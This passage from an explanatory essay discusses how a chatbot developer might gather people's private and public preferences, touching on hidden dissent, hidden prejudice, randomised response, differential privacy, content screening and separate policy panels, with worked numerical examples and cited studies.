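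Two invented requests to a chatbot show how these people would affect training. One user wants ideas for an anniversary present, and the chatbot can either assume that his partner is a woman or make no assumption. Another wants to get out of working for a gay manager, and the chatbot can either help him write a complaint or decline. Suppose that everyone who is not heterosexual prefers the answer that makes no assumption, that everyone unhappy with a gay manager prefers the complaint, and that everyone else prefers the other answer in each case. Real people would not divide so neatly. With public answers, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores favours the majority's answer by 2.06 for the present and 1.64 for the manager. With private answers, the gaps shrink to 1.48 and 0.99. Privacy therefore helps both minorities by a similar amount, but the majority's answer still scores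 higher in both cases.

### Why rules about motive conflict with privacy

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, is another way to protect people who answer sensitive questions. Each person privately spins a pointer that lands on "truth" three quarters of the time and on "opposite" one quarter of the time, and then answers yes or no as the pointer tells them. Nobody else sees the pointer, so a yes might mean no. But the researcher knows how often the pointer reverses an answer and can correct the total. If p is the chance of a truthful answer and π is the share of people who hold the view, then

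share answering yes = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

and rearranging this gives the estimate:

π = (share answering yes − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Suppose 270 people in 1,000 would be unhappy with a gay manager. About 202 of them tell the truth and say yes. Of the other 730, about 183 get "opposite" and also say yes, which makes 385 in all. The formula gives (0.385 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.27. Only about half of the people who said yes hold the view, so a yes reveals little about any one of them.

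The estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. A direct question put to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of less than 3, and a list experiment of that size would have one of about 12. But randomised response depends on people following an odd instruction. Someone who has nothing against gay managers may refuse to say that he does, even when the pointer's result requires it. If a fifth of the 183 refused, the estimate would fall from 27 to about 20 per cent.

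Both methods give the developer a total for the group and conceal who holds the view, so she can't apply a rule that depends on why a particular person hides it. Suppose she wants to count people who conceal their disapproval out of fear but leave out those who conceal it out of shame. She can't find the ashamed ones to question them or to remove their ratings from the training data. If she questioned all 385 people who said yes, nearly half would have no disapproval to explain.

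She could add the motive to the protected question by asking whether people would be unhappy with a gay manager and are ashamed of feeling that way. Suppose the estimate from another 1,000 people is 100. Subtracting that from 270 leaves 170 who would be unhappy but are not ashamed of it, though the errors in the two estimates combine, so the true number could be between about 90 and 250. She could then adjust the group's total but not any individual's influence, and she would still be relying on what people say about their own motives.

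An ordinary anonymous survey avoids this problem because it keeps each person's answers together, so the developer could ask about motives and sort the replies. But it protects participants less, because they have to trust that nobody will trace them, and a person who explains in detail why he hides a view may reveal his identity.

A content criterion works with totals because the developer knows which question produced the figure of 270 and can decide not to act on it without knowing anything about the people counted. So the better she protects people who hide their views, the more she has to rely on content to sort those views.

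Privacy researchers who work on AI have mostly tried to protect answers that people have already given. *Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas* (2019) protects voters in a system that builds a model of each voter's moral preferences and averages the models. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026), Qi, Wang and Wang trained language models to predict answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics and the roles of men and women. They were worried because an attacker with access to a model trained on regional averages could often tell which region a set of answers came from.

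Qi and colleagues took 94 questions and reduced everyone's answers to each one to a single label, such as the median. They then used randomised response on the label:

chance of keeping the label = e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

K is the number of possible answers, and ε sets how much the result may reveal, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. With two possible answers and an ε of 1.1, the chance of keeping the label is 75 per cent, the same as for Warner's pointer in the example.

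This simple method predicted the survey answers better at most privacy settings than adding noise during training did. Its errors fell quickly as ε rose towards 10, then levelled off at about the error of a model with no protection. But with four possible answers, the method changes about 13 per cent of labels when ε is 3 and fewer than 1 in 2,000 when ε is 9. Qi and colleagues had 1,500 training examples, so when ε is 9 the method would change less than one label on average, which is largely why the model does well at that setting.

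The technique protects the survey's results but doesn't make people more honest. Respondents to the World Values Survey, most of whom speak to an interviewer face to face, decided what to reveal before anyone added noise. Taking the median also removes minority views, whether or not people hid them. For example, if 270 people answer yes and 730 answer no, the label is no. To learn about hidden views, a developer would have to let people randomise their own answers before anyone sees them.

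### Counting only what people say openly

A developer has good reasons to use only public answers. People who openly state a preference can explain it, and others can challenge it. She doesn't pry into anyone's private opinions, and social disapproval keeps out some prejudice without her having to censor it. In the example, it keeps out the objections of 108 of the 270 people who would be unhappy with a gay manager.

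But the other 162 say so openly, so the developer still needs a rule about content if she wants to keep prejudice out. By relying on disapproval, she also loses 73 of the 186 people who are not heterosexual, and she would lose more in a place that punished support for gay people more harshly. The main drawback of this design is that people who could punish a view also unintentionally determine what the system learns.

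What people say openly also depends on how a developer asks. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) argues that, in both opinion polls and newer AI tools for finding agreement, the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences, and that researchers seldom capture these objectively.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that three public collections of human judgements about chatbot answers differed greatly in how often people preferred the more agreeable answer. An AI grader scored how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim. When a user made a mistaken claim about morality or relationships, people in Chatbot Arena, where anyone can compare two chatbots, preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points among the paid workers who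 judged answers for Anthropic. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, people preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people may see their task differently in each setting. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may choose whichever answer he likes best, while someone in a study of values may think harder about what a chatbot ought to say. That resembles the difference between private and public preferences, but the comparison can't establish such a difference, because the collections also differ in their claims and chatbots. Still, a developer who used only one collection could easily mistake the effect of its setting for what people in general want.

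Some researchers try to avoid asking people by having a language model play thousands of survey respondents, but this produces another version of the public answer. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) gave three models 5,441 invented profiles, with details such as race, age, party and church attendance, and asked them ten questions from the American National Election Studies. The simulated respondents leaned more towards the socially approved answers than the human respondents had.

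Two of the three models came closer to the human answers when they were asked, in neutral words, what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think. But most of the improvements may not carry over to other questions, and asking the models to be sincere did not consistently help. On every question where Chapala and colleagues identified a socially approved answer, it was also the more left-wing one, so the models' political slant may explain part of the result.

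The researchers suspect that much of the bias comes from developers training models not to express harmful stereotypes. If so, a developer who used simulated people to look for hidden prejudice would find less than there is, partly because she had trained the models not to express it. Better wording would not solve the problem for dissent either, because the researchers judged success by how closely the models matched people's survey answers, and some of those people may have been hiding their views too.

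### Counting every private answer

The best argument for collecting private answers and counting them all is that it treats people equally. Nobody at the company decides whose conscience matters, and a frightened person's opinion counts as much as a confident one's, as in a secret ballot. The main drawback is that the 270 people who would be unhappy with a gay manager gain influence over how a chatbot treats the 186 who are not heterosexual. Private answers also reflect past pressure on people's beliefs.

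A private answer may also be a poor guide to what a person would do. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, discusses this gap between attitudes and behaviour as a problem for developers who learn from preferences. In the classic study, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple in the early 1930s. Of about 250 hotels and restaurants, only one turned them away. When he later wrote to the same places, more than 90 per cent of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. The people who answered the letters may not have been those who had served the couple, but a system that learned from the letters would have discriminated more than the businesses did.

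Counting everyone also leaves open how to combine their answers. If the majority always wins, the private preferences of 186 people in 1,000 have no effect. Averaging gives them some weight, but Feffer (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, raises doubts about how stable and fair averages of people's moral preferences are, and discusses alternatives such as randomised dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preference. In the example, this method would produce the answer that makes no assumption about the user's partner 18.6 per cent of the time and the complaint about the gay manager 27 per cent of the time, so it would give the smaller group some influence but the prejudiced group more.

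Some evidence suggests that keeping minority ratings in the training data can make a model less toxic. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers about gender. Raters disagreed about the same answer about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers trained some models on every rating and others on the majority's rating for each answer. Training on every rating reduced toxic output by about 53 per cent more than majority voting did.

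This helps answer the worry that including minority opinions will always make a chatbot nastier. It doesn't settle the matter, because the models that learned from every rating may have improved partly because they had more examples. The researchers also used a language model to score toxicity, so they had already chosen a standard for judging content. And Ali and colleagues were studying open disagreement. Their participants worked through paid accounts, gave their age, ethnicity and politics, and knew that their ratings would help train future models, so anyone with a view to hide had reasons to keep hiding it.

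No published study appears to have tested hidden dissent and hidden prejudice together in people's feedback on AI. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning raters to give their judgements either under their own names or anonymously. Both groups would need to compare AI answers on some subjects where people are likely to hide dissent and others where they are likely to hide prejudice. Until someone does this, the claim that anonymous feedback would bring out both rests on surveys and experiments about other things.

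### Screening private answers by content

A developer who collects private answers can screen them by content before they reach the system. This protects people from others' hidden prejudices while still counting the 73 who had hidden their sexuality. The main drawback is that the developer's own mistakes, or her society's, affect what she removes. Someone screening answers in Charleston in 1835 would probably have removed those of abolitionists.

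Screening also has limits. If the developer drops the preferences of the 270 people who favour the complaint about a gay manager, the remaining 730 all choose the other answer. The reward model's formula then has no finite best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores, because a larger gap always fits a unanimous vote better. The developer has in effect written a rule, and it would be clearer to say so. In the anniversary present example, she has nobody to remove, and the 186 are outvoted by the other 814. If she thinks a chatbot should not guess the sex of a user's partner, she has to instruct it not to.

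Developers also judge content before they collect any answers. According to *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* (2026), developers of systems that learn a moral policy from people's votes on hypothetical dilemmas first choose which features of a case to put to the vote, whom to ask and how to word the questions. For example, a developer asking the public who should get a donated kidney first may let voters consider the patient's age but not their religion. Leaving out religion is probably right, but it leaves no record of how many people would have used it, so nobody can learn about the prejudice or argue with those who hold it.

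Public-input exercises can also remove views after people submit them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers removed hateful proposals, among others, and then looked for rules that had support across the different groups of voters. Removing hateful proposals filters views by their content, while requiring broad support excludes any view that one large group dislikes, however decent. In most periods of history, a proposal to abolish slavery would have passed the check for hate but failed for lack of support.

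### Reporting everything and deciding separately

In the remaining design, the developer finds out as much as she can about what people privately think, but keeps that work separate from training. She might use a veiled question or randomised response to estimate how many people hold a view, and anonymous interviews to learn their reasons. She would report both, even for views she finds repugnant. A panel would then decide which views the system should follow, publish its reasons and write those views into the system's rules. Ratings would still guide ordinary matters, such as whether an explanation is clear.

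This design lets outsiders see a wrong decision and object to it, which they can't do when the developer screens answers inside the training data. It seems the best of the designs for contested moral questions, where a developer is most likely to be wrong without knowing it.

It also suits what private methods can do. Ali and colleagues collected answers on 1,761 pairs of requests and responses, with about three raters for each. Even a rough veiled estimate, with a margin of 9 points, takes about 2,000 people, so veiling every pair would take 3.5 million answers. A developer could do this for perhaps a few dozen policy questions, such as whether a chatbot should help someone avoid a gay colleague.

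OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did something similar with open answers in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to rank responses to contested requests and explain their rankings. Staff compared the results with the company's written rules for its models, made some of the changes participants wanted and declined to make others. Collecting preferences was therefore a separate step from deciding whether to act on them. But participants ranked the responses directly, so the exercise could not estimate how many of them were hiding a view.

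The main drawback of deciding separately is that it gives a lot of power to whoever decides. A company could collect uncomfortable findings and still do what it had planned. Publishing the reasons for its decision makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Adding outsiders to the panel would help only if they included both people whom the hidden views could harm and people who might hold hidden dissent. The second group is hard to recruit because its members conceal their views.

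Li describes a study in which people from historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI, and their rules differed from those developers had written. Discussions like these can show why people want something, which a count of answers can't. But Li also warns that such methods depend on a community's social institutions for taking part, and so could worsen existing inequalities. For example, gay people in a city with community centres can send representatives to a discussion, while those in a town where all gay people hide their sexuality have nobody to send. An anonymous survey may be the only way to hear from them.

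The developer also has to tell participants what will happen to their answers. Someone who takes a risk to reveal a private view may reasonably expect it to count, and may feel cheated if a panel later rejects it. If the developer explains beforehand that answers won't be counted as votes, some people will decide not to bother. Those who most fear exposure have the most reason to drop out, so she would need to convince them that the protection works before asking them anything.
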